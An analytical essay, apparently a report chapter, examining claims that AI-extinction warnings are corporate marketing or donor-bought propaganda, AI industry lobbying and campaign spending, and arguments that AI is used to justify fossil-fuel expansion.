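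Climate science also had a period in which doubt was reasonable. In 1979, before anyone could clearly detect warming in temperature records, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney first gave the 1.5 to 4.5°C range for climate sensitivity. Scientists could still reasonably want more data that year, and the word "denier" became accurate only later, for people who kept the same doubts after measurements had clearly shown warming. AI researchers do not yet have an estimate as well founded as Charney's, so most of their disagreements still resemble those among climate scientists in 1979.

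## The claim that AI doom is marketing, and the claim that it is bought by donors

People who distrust warnings that AI could cause human extinction often question the motives behind them. AI ethics critics say that AI companies spread the fear because it makes their products look powerful. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that wealthy donors had paid to spread it in order to bring AI under political control. Sacks sees most AI companies as victims of this effort, but he and the ethics critics both blame Anthropic.

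### Why fear might sell AI

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call such talk "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of a supposedly world-ending technology and makes its builders look "powerful— if not godlike". Meanwhile, they argue, people overlook cases like that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in 2020 because facial recognition had misidentified him. They add that some sellers of AI seem to believe their own marketing.

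Philip Ball made a similar case after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Ball thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a "myth of super-smart men" who make things nobody else can understand, and that the supposed danger of AI flatters their genius. He was dismayed that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent risk of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." But Ball also thinks the companies have come to believe the myth, so he is not accusing them of lying. He says the real counterargument is about the framing, not the probabilities. His complaint is fair as a criticism of journalism, but framing the risk better would not change how an AI system behaves.

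*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says extinction talk could bring companies good publicity, influence over regulators, and a chance to call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on present ones. It adds that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that helps its target in this way. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI that cannot do what its makers promise, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about a technology. One of its examples is Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. That worry depends on accepting the vendors' claims without checking them. It might lead to a ban at protests, but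 employers could still use the same unreliable software to screen job applicants.

The term "criti-hype" suits criticism of emotion recognition because there is good evidence that faces do not reliably reveal feelings. It suits a warning about AI only if the warning exaggerates what AI can do, and that has become harder to argue. Bender and Hanna, writing in late 2024, suggested calling AI "mathy maths". Since then, AI has solved mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades and has broken into real computer systems. A prediction that AI will soon overpower humanity could still be criti-hype, because it may rely on the companies' own forecasts of progress.

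Some critics on the left are tired of this argument. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, consider it "dangerously inadequate" to dismiss AI as hype, or AI doom as advertising, while people are losing their jobs to AI.

### What Sacks's billion dollars counts

In November 2025, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks put its cost at $1 billion and called this "propaganda money". Earlier that year, Sacks described warnings about job losses as part of an "influence operation" whose goal was "Global AI Governance".

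His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to four donors: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one" rather than grassroots.

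Weiss-Blatt explained the total in a post on X, preserved in a bookmark collection titled *Test Information Space*. Two earlier summaries of public data had come to $500 million and $883 million. Neither included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, so she added it and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Nearly all of the institute's money came from one gift of cryptocurrency by Buterin in 2021. The $665 million makes up between 43 and 57 percent of the new totals, and it is the amount the institute received, not the amount it had spent on persuasion.

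Much of the rest paid for research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts AI-safety research grants from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, at $336 million. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits. Sacks's supporters could reply that research also shapes opinion, since newspapers report alarming experiments, but the same is true of medical research.

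Weiss-Blatt has good evidence that a few rich people finance most of this field. Sacks goes further and claims that their money turned Americans against AI. He cites a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index gives the same two figures, along with 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. Sacks's claim does not easily explain why the Dutch are slightly more pessimistic than Americans.

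If donors had bought public opinion, we would also expect the public to share their fears. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead. In the 2025 message test described earlier, extinction mobilized people less than any other theme, and the revolt against data centers in 2026 was mostly about electricity bills. The donors may have had more success with officials and journalists, whose views polls of the general public do not measure.

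### The fear is older than the companies and the donors

The fear of an AI catastrophe is older than the companies and donors accused of inventing it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity would need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky was running a mailing list on superintelligence by 2001, eight years before effective altruism took shape. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk only in 2015.

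The company founders mostly took the idea from people like Yudkowsky. Émile Torres traces the connections in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Yudkowsky helped found an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they started DeepMind. Hassabis asked Peter Thiel for money at the conference, and Thiel put in $1.85 million. Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded of the danger, invested in DeepMind the next year and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Altman has written that Yudkowsky got many people interested in human-level AI and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

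Torres concludes that people who warn of AI doom have done more to speed up AI than the accelerationists, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. The history gives more support to the charge that they sped up AI than to the charge that they want to be in charge of it, since Yudkowsky now wants to stop the companies he helped inspire. It also leaves the marketing claim with less to explain, because companies did not invent the fear, though they may have found it useful.

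### What the companies lobby for

Critics say companies want regulation because it would shut out smaller rivals. Their best evidence is from May 2023, when Altman told a Senate hearing that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI systems. Licensing would have suited OpenAI, which was then in the lead and could afford the legal costs.

OpenAI later moved away from that position. In 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have covered few small rivals. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

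Most of the industry's political money in 2026 went the same way. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterm elections. The largest network is Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped start. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

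Anthropic is the exception, having given $40 million to Public First Action, which favors stricter rules, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). If the center's total includes all of that money, other donors gave about $140 million, three and a half times as much.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and ran unsuccessfully for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the rival networks spent $50.7 million on the year's primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. After that the networks avoided attention, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the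 networks backed still lost.

The companies that warn most do not tend to spend the most on lobbyists. In the table, Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the others come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | What its chief executive has said about the danger |
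|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million, January to June | Sundar Pichai said in 2023 that humanity could lose control of the technology |
| Meta | $5.9 million, July to September | Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016 |
| Microsoft | About $5 million, January to June | Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving |
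| Anthropic | $3.53 million, January to June | Dario Amodei signed the 2023 extinction statement |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million, January to June | Altman signed it too, but said months later that he did not expect extinction |

Meta spent more on lobbying in three months than Anthropic did in six. But Anthropic's spending nearly tripled from a year earlier, and OpenAI's nearly doubled. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, shows that the rise continued, with OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spending $7.5 million from July to September, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

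In a single election cycle, AI developers and investors gave political groups more than half as much as Open Philanthropy had given to safety research since 2015. These figures also bear on Sacks's account, because if money alone decided what Americans thought about AI, the industry should have been winning.

Anthropic's case is harder to judge because the company does lobby for rules. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". The rules Anthropic has backed so far do little to hinder its competitors. California's Senate Bill 53, which it endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic. A coordinated slowdown like the one Amodei proposed in September 2026 could help the company more, since it would tend to preserve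 the lead of whoever was ahead. But Anthropic also angered the Trump administration in 2025 by opposing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which was risky for a company that wants government contracts.

### Who warns without a stake

Some warnings have come from people who had no AI product to sell or who spoke against their own financial interest, which suggests that the warnings are not only advertising. Hinton left Google before he spoke freely, and Yoshua Bengio never joined a large AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and criticized OpenAI while still holding equity in it.

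Sacks could answer that the donors fund such people. Open Philanthropy has funded Stuart Russell's research center at Berkeley since 2016, and both it and Tallinn supported the nonprofit that Bengio started in 2025. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit as well. But Russell and Bengio issued their warnings before those grants, which suggests that the donors chose people who already agreed with them. Such selection can still distort a debate, because a researcher who became alarmed in 2023 could apply to more foundations than one who became less alarmed.

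The survey of AI researchers discussed in the previous section drew respondents from far outside this circle, and the median estimate of the risk was still 5 percent. Effective altruist donors helped fund the survey but did not pay the respondents' salaries.

Bender also laments, in a remark Ball quotes, "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI, where people who build the systems are treated as authorities on how they will affect society. Coxon knew a great deal about training models, but that did not make him an expert on how governments would respond to a dangerous one. The objection is sound, but it is about competence, and people can be wrong even when they are honest and nobody is paying them.

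### What investors reward

If AI doom is marketing, companies should talk about extinction when they want money, and Altman's early career fits that pattern. In 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world but that "there'll be great companies" first. Emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman privately told Musk that May that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should get there first. Saying this in private could be evidence of sincerity, but it could also have been a good pitch, since Musk was already worried about AI and later helped fund OpenAI.

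As OpenAI grew, Altman became more cheerful. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. He may have dropped the fear because it had served its purpose, because he had changed his mind, or because he was under pressure from investors. In any of these cases, reassurance had become better for business by 2024. The marketing account can explain OpenAI's first years, but it doesn't easily explain why the company talked less about extinction as it sought more money.

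Larger companies seem to have seen things the same way all along. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm, so he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has probably made more money from AI than anyone, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

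Some investors do pay for caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Anthropic, whose founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, got early money from Moskovitz and Tallinn. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence, a company that had no product. Its investors may have been attracted by its focus on safety, the prospect of superintelligence or Sutskever's reputation.

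Sacks and his podcast co-hosts said in 2025 that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising. Amodei made his best-known prediction of job losses that May, almost exactly halfway between funding rounds that closed in March and September. A company that raises money every six months is always within three months of a round, so any warning it gives will look timed to its fundraising.

The two accounts partly overlap, because some of the donors who fund the warnings own shares in the AI companies. The Next Web observes that whether money for AI safety comes from founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets, "the source is the same handful of companies". Safety groups will therefore have more to spend if AI companies thrive, and a long pause could shrink their budgets. Any financial bias in this field is likely to favor mild rules over a ban.

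### Benefit, motive and truth

Both accounts treat three separate claims as one: that a warning benefits someone, that whoever gave it did so for that benefit, and that it is false. Each claim needs its own evidence. People make the same mistake when they dispute climate warnings by pointing out who gains from them.

The energy company Enron supported climate policy at least partly because it stood to gain from it. Enron traded natural gas, which emits less carbon dioxide than coal when burned, and it hoped to trade emissions permits too. In December 1997 one of its lobbyists wrote from the climate talks in Kyoto that the new treaty would do more for Enron's business than almost any other regulation. The planet has kept warming since then, which shows that a warning can be true even when some of the people who support acting on it stand to profit.

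| Claim | What would show it | Extinction warnings from AI companies | Enron's support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning benefits the speaker | Money, influence or favorable rules that follow from it | Likely for Anthropic and for OpenAI's early years | Yes, by its own estimate |
| The speaker gave it for that reason | Private documents, or warnings that stop when they no longer pay | Unclear; Altman's emails and change of tone fit several motives | Largely yes, on the evidence of the memo |
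| The warning is false | Evidence about AI or about the climate | Evidence about motives cannot settle it | No; measurements confirm the warming |

Motives are often more mixed than Enron's. At a House hearing in 2009, Representative Marsha Blackburn asked Al Gore whether he would profit from a climate bill, since he had invested in green companies. Gore said he gave such profits to a nonprofit, and that anyone who thought he had worked on the issue for 30 years out of greed did not know him. His investments came decades after his first congressional hearings on warming, much as the founding of OpenAI came decades after Turing's prediction. Donations don't show whether a warning is true either. Climate philanthropy receives more than nine times Weiss-Blatt's billion dollars every year, but the amount of heat that carbon dioxide traps doesn't depend on that funding.

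People who play down a danger can profit from doing so too, as fossil-fuel companies have. Sacks is a technology investor, and the Inquirer reports that he has launched an AI super PAC. This doesn't make him insincere. He has not claimed that the danger is imaginary, and in 2024 he wrote that AI of human level or beyond was "a potential successor species". Adelstein replied to him that a risk is no less serious because "some wealthy people agree". By the same reasoning, a risk is no more serious because some wealthy people disagree.

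Motive does matter when a listener has to take someone's word. Nobody needs to trust Gore about warming, because the temperature records are public and many institutions have checked them. Much of the case that AI threatens human extinction still rests on expert judgment, and outsiders cannot inspect the most advanced models. A conflict of interest is therefore a better reason for caution about Amodei's estimate than about Gore's film. The remedy is to give more weight to Hinton, Bengio and others with less to gain, and to require companies to let independent researchers test their models.

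## The claim that AI is used to excuse fossil-fuel expansion

Climate advocates also accuse governments and companies of using AI to justify burning more coal, oil and gas. They aim this charge mostly at people who want more AI, not at people who fear it. Officials say that losing an AI race to China would be worse than warming. Technology executives promise that AI will help solve the climate problem, and utilities say they need new gas plants to meet the demand they forecast from data centers. These statements are on the public record, but it is much harder to show that any of them changed a decision, because some of the people who make them wanted more fossil fuel anyway.

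### The twelve arguments for delay

In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) identified 12 arguments for delaying climate action without outright denying climate change. They began with their own list and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from four countries. Each argument is a way of answering "no" to one of four questions.

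| Category | Question | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our responsibility to act? | Individualism; whataboutism; the "free rider" excuse |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Are transformative changes necessary? | Technological optimism; fossil fuel solutionism; all talk, little action; no sticks, just carrots |
| Emphasize the downsides | Is it desirable to act, given the costs? | Appeal to social justice; appeal to well-being; policy perfectionism |
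| Surrender | Is it still possible to act? | Change is impossible; doomism |

Whataboutism means pointing to a bigger polluter, often China. Fossil fuel solutionism means presenting the oil and gas industry as part of the solution, and "no sticks, just carrots" means accepting subsidies but rejecting taxes and bans. Policy perfectionism means demanding so much caution about losing public support that little gets done.

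Many of these arguments are partly true, and people often make them in good faith. A minister who says a carbon tax would hurt poor families may be right. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, suggest looking at the speaker's interests, behavior and track record to tell an honest worry from a tactic. They treat the result as a degree of confidence about the speaker's motive, since nobody can observe a motive directly.

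DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (2026) argues that delay has largely replaced denial. The influence of delay arguments is less certain. Lamb and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis could not show how these arguments affect climate politics. In *Beyond denial*, Rhodes and Kulin (2026) put 48 statements based on the list of 12 arguments to 1,580 Americans. Beliefs matching most of the arguments were widespread, and some were more closely related than others to what people wanted from government. But a single survey can't show whether the arguments turned people against climate policy or appealed to people who already disliked it.

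### Mann's case against doomism

The climate scientist Michael Mann has written extensively about the last argument in the table. In his 2021 book *The New Climate War*, he argued that the effects of warming had become too obvious to deny, so companies that profit from fossil fuels, and their allies, had turned to other tactics, including "despair-mongering". Someone who thinks catastrophe is certain has no reason to campaign, vote on the issue or put up with a carbon tax, and so is as little threat to an oil company as someone who thinks warming is a hoax.

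Mann and Hotez, in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an extract from their 2025 book, say online doomers also help polluters by dividing people who ought to be allies. When scientists say there is still time to act, these doomers accuse them of peddling "hopium". Mann also objects to what he calls soft doomism, the view that cutting emissions can no longer prevent disaster. He says it leads people to settle for adaptation or risky technical fixes, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

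In *The Manichean Mann*, Hulme (2021) accepts that vested interests have obstructed climate policy but thinks Mann sees them everywhere. He counted 52 mentions of the Koch brothers, the oil billionaires who funded conservative causes, in Mann's book. His criticism is fair when applied to doomism, because much climate despair has nothing to do with oil money. Lamb and colleagues, for example, illustrate doomism with a quote from a New Yorker essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen.

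The soft-doomist label is also too broad. Mann and Hotez apply it to James Hansen, partly because he wrote that the 1.5°C and 2°C targets were dead. They object that he confuses a political forecast with a physical limit. That distinction matters, but most of the IPCC contributors in the Guardian's 2024 survey shared his pessimism about politics. Nor has his pessimism about the targets made him passive, since he has campaigned for a carbon fee for many years.

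The evidence on whether gloom discourages people is mixed. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Bleak information about the climate made people more willing to share climate messages online but did not make them work harder at a tedious task that funded tree planting. The experiment tested the effect of bad news, though, while Mann's argument is about the belief that it is too late to act.

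### Burgum and the "real existential threat"

Doug Burgum, President Trump's Interior secretary, has repeatedly called losing an AI race a worse danger than climate change. In April 2025 he told a Semafor summit in Washington that past energy policy had treated "a degree of temperature change in 2100" as the biggest existential threat. He thought the real one was perhaps a nuclear weapon (he later specified Iran's) or "losing the AI arms race to China". The Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming* reports that he was defending coal, oil and gas plants that can run around the clock. Days earlier his department had announced emergency permits that would cut the review of fossil-fuel and mining projects, but not wind and solar projects, to 28 days at most.

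He was blunter at an AI summit that summer. *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race*, a statement by the environmental advocacy group Climate Power, quotes him as saying "there are two existential threats, and neither one of them is climate change". The two he named were Iran's nuclear program and the AI race.

On September 10 he made the argument again in Italy, at the gas industry conference Gastech, where he was promoting American natural gas. Schonhardt and Hiar (2025) report in *Burgum* that he told journalists "the real existential threat right now is not a degree of climate change" but losing the AI race for lack of electricity. He called rising temperatures "all solvable". His figure of one degree is plausible, since most of the IPCC contributors in the Guardian's survey expected at least another degree this century. They would disagree with him about how much harm that warming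 would do.

Burgum feared that China would get the most powerful AI systems first; he was not saying that AI itself is dangerous. AI catastrophe advocates mostly want the race to stop, though a few fear both AI itself and China getting it first. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that superintelligence could escape human control but argued that the United States had to build it before China did. He recommended natural gas as a fast way to power it and complained that climate commitments stood in the way. His position is close to Burgum's but unusual among people who warn of an AI catastrophe.

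None of the 12 arguments for delay quite matches Burgum's. His argument comes closest to emphasizing the downsides of climate policy, but the supposed harm is losing the AI race rather than jobs.

His critics point out that the administration was blocking power it said the country urgently needed. By September it had halted work on nearly finished offshore wind farms and canceled a $4.9 billion loan guarantee for a grid upgrade. Wind, solar and batteries had supplied more than 80 percent of new American generating capacity in 2024, while buyers had to wait years for gas turbines. Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeler at Princeton, told Schonhardt and Hiar that obstructing clean energy was "the single biggest threat" to America's ability to shape AI. China, America's rival in AI, had told new data centers in its national hubs to get 80 percent of their electricity from clean sources.

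Burgum replies that the wind doesn't always blow and the sun doesn't always shine, while data centers run day and night. That is a reason to build some gas plants or batteries, but not to stop a wind farm that is almost complete. When the journalists asked why the administration was canceling clean projects, a department spokesperson called the questions "sensational and ill-informed" and did not answer them.

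By Lamb and Mattila's tests, the gap between Burgum's words and behavior suggests that his argument was at least partly an excuse. His track record as governor of North Dakota is less clear. He set a goal of making the state carbon neutral by 2030, relying on carbon capture, and the state gets about 40 percent of its electricity from wind and other renewables.

The argument also appears in official policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised to "reject radical climate dogma" in order to build data centers and the power to run them. The plan recommended excusing data centers from some environmental reviews and preventing the "premature decommissioning" of power plants, according to Utility Dive, an energy trade publication. Power the Future, a group that speaks for energy workers, praised the plan under the heading "Scrapping Climate Dogma".

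AI was probably not the reason for most of this policy. Trump had opposed wind farms for more than a decade, and his first administration tried to rescue coal plants without mentioning AI. In 2017 Energy Secretary Rick Perry proposed extra payments for coal and nuclear plants, arguing that they made the grid more resilient, but federal regulators unanimously rejected the idea. Fear of losing to China may have helped a similar policy win support in 2025, but nobody has shown that the policy would have failed without that fear. The recommendation to exempt data centers from reviews is different, since it would make no sense without a desire to build more data centers.

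### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the best-known version of the promise that AI will fix the climate. In October 2024 he spoke at a Washington summit held by a think tank that he funds, according to the technology newsletter Disconnect. When the interviewer asked whether AI's energy needs were compatible with climate goals, Schmidt said "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" because people are not organized to do it, ITPro reported. He added that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

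Schmidt's answer combines two of the arguments for delay, "change is impossible" and technological optimism. It also fits what Mann calls soft doomism, which is giving up on the target and then putting faith in a technical fix. Mann's complaint therefore applies better to Schmidt, an AI enthusiast, than to most people who fear AI, since they generally say that disaster can still be prevented.

In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus asks whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet, and notes that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build it. The bet makes sense only if limits on AI's energy use would prevent AI from helping the climate, but a government could refuse to permit gas-powered data centers and still use AI to run its grid.

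Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a 2024 essay quoted by Elsayed-Ali (2025), listing "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that nearly limitless intelligence would bring. No one has tied either man's remark to a particular gas plant or a weakened rule. Google's emissions were already rising when Schmidt spoke, and he had left its parent company's board five years earlier.

### What *The AI Climate Hoax* counted

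Companies make more specific promises in their sustainability reports. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), a study for environmental groups, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. He took them from eight sources and classified each by the kind of AI involved and the best evidence cited for it.

Only 26 percent of the claims cited published academic research, while 29 percent cited corporate publications, 8 percent cited news media, institutions or unpublished papers, and 36 percent cited nothing. Joshi also found that 97 percent of the claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as software that forecasts wind or analyzes satellite images. Only four concerned consumer chatbots and similar tools, and he found no case where these tools had verifiably and substantially cut emissions. One of the four claims was that an AI assistant helps programmers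 write code up to 55 percent faster.

His main conclusion is that companies use the benefits of traditional AI to defend the pollution from generative AI. He cites projections by Schneider Electric, an energy-management company, in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. If so, a company could keep the wind forecasts without building most of the planned data centers.

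Some of Joshi's best evidence comes from following footnotes. Google said for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030, including in an April 2025 policy paper aimed at the European Union. Joshi traced the figure to a blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". Google also said that its solar-mapping tool would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, but the footnotes showed that this was the total benefit of the solar panels, not the extra benefit of using the tool.

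But counting claims is a crude way to judge a technology, since one large, well-supported benefit could outweigh many trivial ones. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft, and two were chapters of the same International Energy Agency report. Joshi also counted some generative AI as traditional, including chatbots trained only on a narrow set of documents, which raises the 97 percent figure. He did not test the mathematical models behind the largest estimates, and he accepts that some AI tools have produced measured reductions. His findings therefore do not justify the word "hoax", though many of the claims he examined are poorly supported.

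Useful AI and power-hungry AI may not stay separate, either. Joshi collected his claims in September and October 2025, and general-purpose models have since improved enough to make it more plausible that they could help design a better battery. That possibility supports battery research but doesn't justify burning gas in the meantime.

### What Stern and colleagues assumed

The strongest estimate on the other side comes from *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Stern is a climate economist at the London School of Economics, and several of his co-authors work at Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy. Their estimate of AI's yearly savings, mentioned earlier, covers only three sectors but still exceeds the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes they expected all the world's data centers to add by 2035.

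For each sector, they asked how far AI could make a clean technology cheaper, more attractive or easier to get. They converted the answers into market shares using S-shaped curves, which describe how past technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. For power and cars, they also estimated efficiency gains.

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Yearly saving (billion tonnes) |
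|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more from the same capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18–33% of the market, or 27–50% in a more ambitious case, instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | More people share vehicles, and electric cars' share rises by 25–28 percentage points | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

More than half of the highest total depends on people giving up much of their meat and dairy within a decade because AI has made the substitutes cheap and tasty. Even without that sector, power and cars would save about 2.3 billion tonnes, more than the highest estimate for data centers. Most of that saving comes from the 20 percent gain for solar and wind. Better forecasting reduces the electricity that grids waste when they can't absorb it, but in most countries this waste is well under a tenth of solar and wind output, so the full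 gain would also require other improvements.

Stern and colleagues estimated data-center emissions cautiously, and even their lowest figure is higher than the 350 million tonnes that the IEA expected for 2035. But they left out AI's effect on polluting industries and rebound effects, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. The enabled-emissions study published in the same journal in August 2026 covers part of what they left out and finds a net increase in emissions. Stern and colleagues criticize technology companies for not fully disclosing the methods behind earlier estimates, but their own data are available only on request.

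The 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes are a potential, not a forecast. In a statement published by Systemiq, Stern and colleagues warn that without public policy, the commercial incentives to use AI in these ways "may be weak". They want governments to steer AI toward such uses and encourage data centers to run on renewable power. An executive who cites their numbers as a reason to leave AI companies alone is ignoring this part of their recommendations.

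Google's use of the 5 to 10 percent figure in Brussels is the clearest documented case of a company using the promise to influence policy. Neither Joshi's study nor the paper by Stern and colleagues shows that such promises persuaded a regulator to approve a fuel project or weaken a climate rule.

### Demand forecasts and gas plants

Naomi Klein, a writer and professor of climate justice, thinks AI has rescued the fossil-fuel industry. In a 2026 interview published by the AI Now Institute, she describes a "three-legged stool" of technology companies, fossil-fuel companies and the state. Trump can repeal climate rules, she says, but he can't create new customers for gas, and "that is what AI has done". She gives the example of Canada, which built facilities to export liquefied natural gas. Asian buyers wanted less than expected, and now Canadians are talking about data centers that would use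 the gas. McKibben suggested in October 2025 that AI's main use may be to give the fossil-fuel industry "one last reason to expand".

The effect on the climate depends on whether the demand is real. If it is, as Klein's lifeline metaphor implies, the new plants will run and emit carbon dioxide. If it is inflated, as McKibben suspects, many will stand idle, and the main harm will be higher electricity bills and losses for investors. Idle plants can still hurt the climate later, because a utility that has already paid for one has less reason to build something cleaner. But critics can't consistently count the full emissions of every proposed plant while saying that nobody will need the power.

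As described earlier, McKibben cites the coal industry's 1999 forecast, and the unneeded power plants that followed, as a warning. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later made more careful forecasts for data centers, assuming that current trends would continue.

| Forecast | Prediction for the United States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coal industry, 1999 | Information technology uses half of all electricity by 2020 | Data centers used about 2% in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023 |
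| EPA, 2007 | Data centers use more than 100 TWh in 2011 | They used about 60 to 70 TWh in 2014 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | Data centers use about 73 TWh in 2020 | They used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023 |

The early forecasts were too high because engineers made servers far more efficient and companies moved their computing into large, well-run sites. From about 2017, AI hardware spread faster than efficiency improved, and forecasters began to guess too low. The record therefore doesn't show that such forecasts are always inflated.

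McKibben's account of unneeded power plants is also simpler than the history. Most of the plants that American companies built in the early 2000s burned gas, not coal. Deregulation and cheap, efficient turbines encouraged the boom at least as much as the internet did. Many owners lost money, but once fracking made gas cheap, those plants replaced a lot of coal power and lowered emissions.

The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University takes the wide gap between estimates by Goldman Sachs and the gas producer EQT as a sign of how uncertain AI's energy needs still are. It also cites a Duke University study which found that the existing American grid could supply almost 100 gigawatts of large new users if they briefly cut their consumption when demand peaks, giving up about half a percent of their yearly electricity. If data centers agreed to that, utilities would need far fewer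 new plants, even if the demand forecasts were right.

Utilities have a reason to prefer high demand forecasts. *Gas-Fired Intelligence, Part 2*, published by Marc Andreessen's investment firm a16z, explains that in much of the United States a utility is a monopoly whose profit depends on how much it builds. Once regulators approve a plant, the utility charges customers for its cost plus a return, whether or not the plant could compete on an open market. Investors who want more AI are describing the same incentive to overbuild that AI's climate critics complain about.

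Data-center demand has influenced actual decisions, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence for Burgum's race or Schmidt's promise. In August 2025, Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants totaling more than 2 gigawatts, mainly to serve a data center Meta was building. Those plants have a real customer, so "excuse" is the wrong word for that case. A better complaint is that gas plants last for decades, while Meta's contract is for 15 years.

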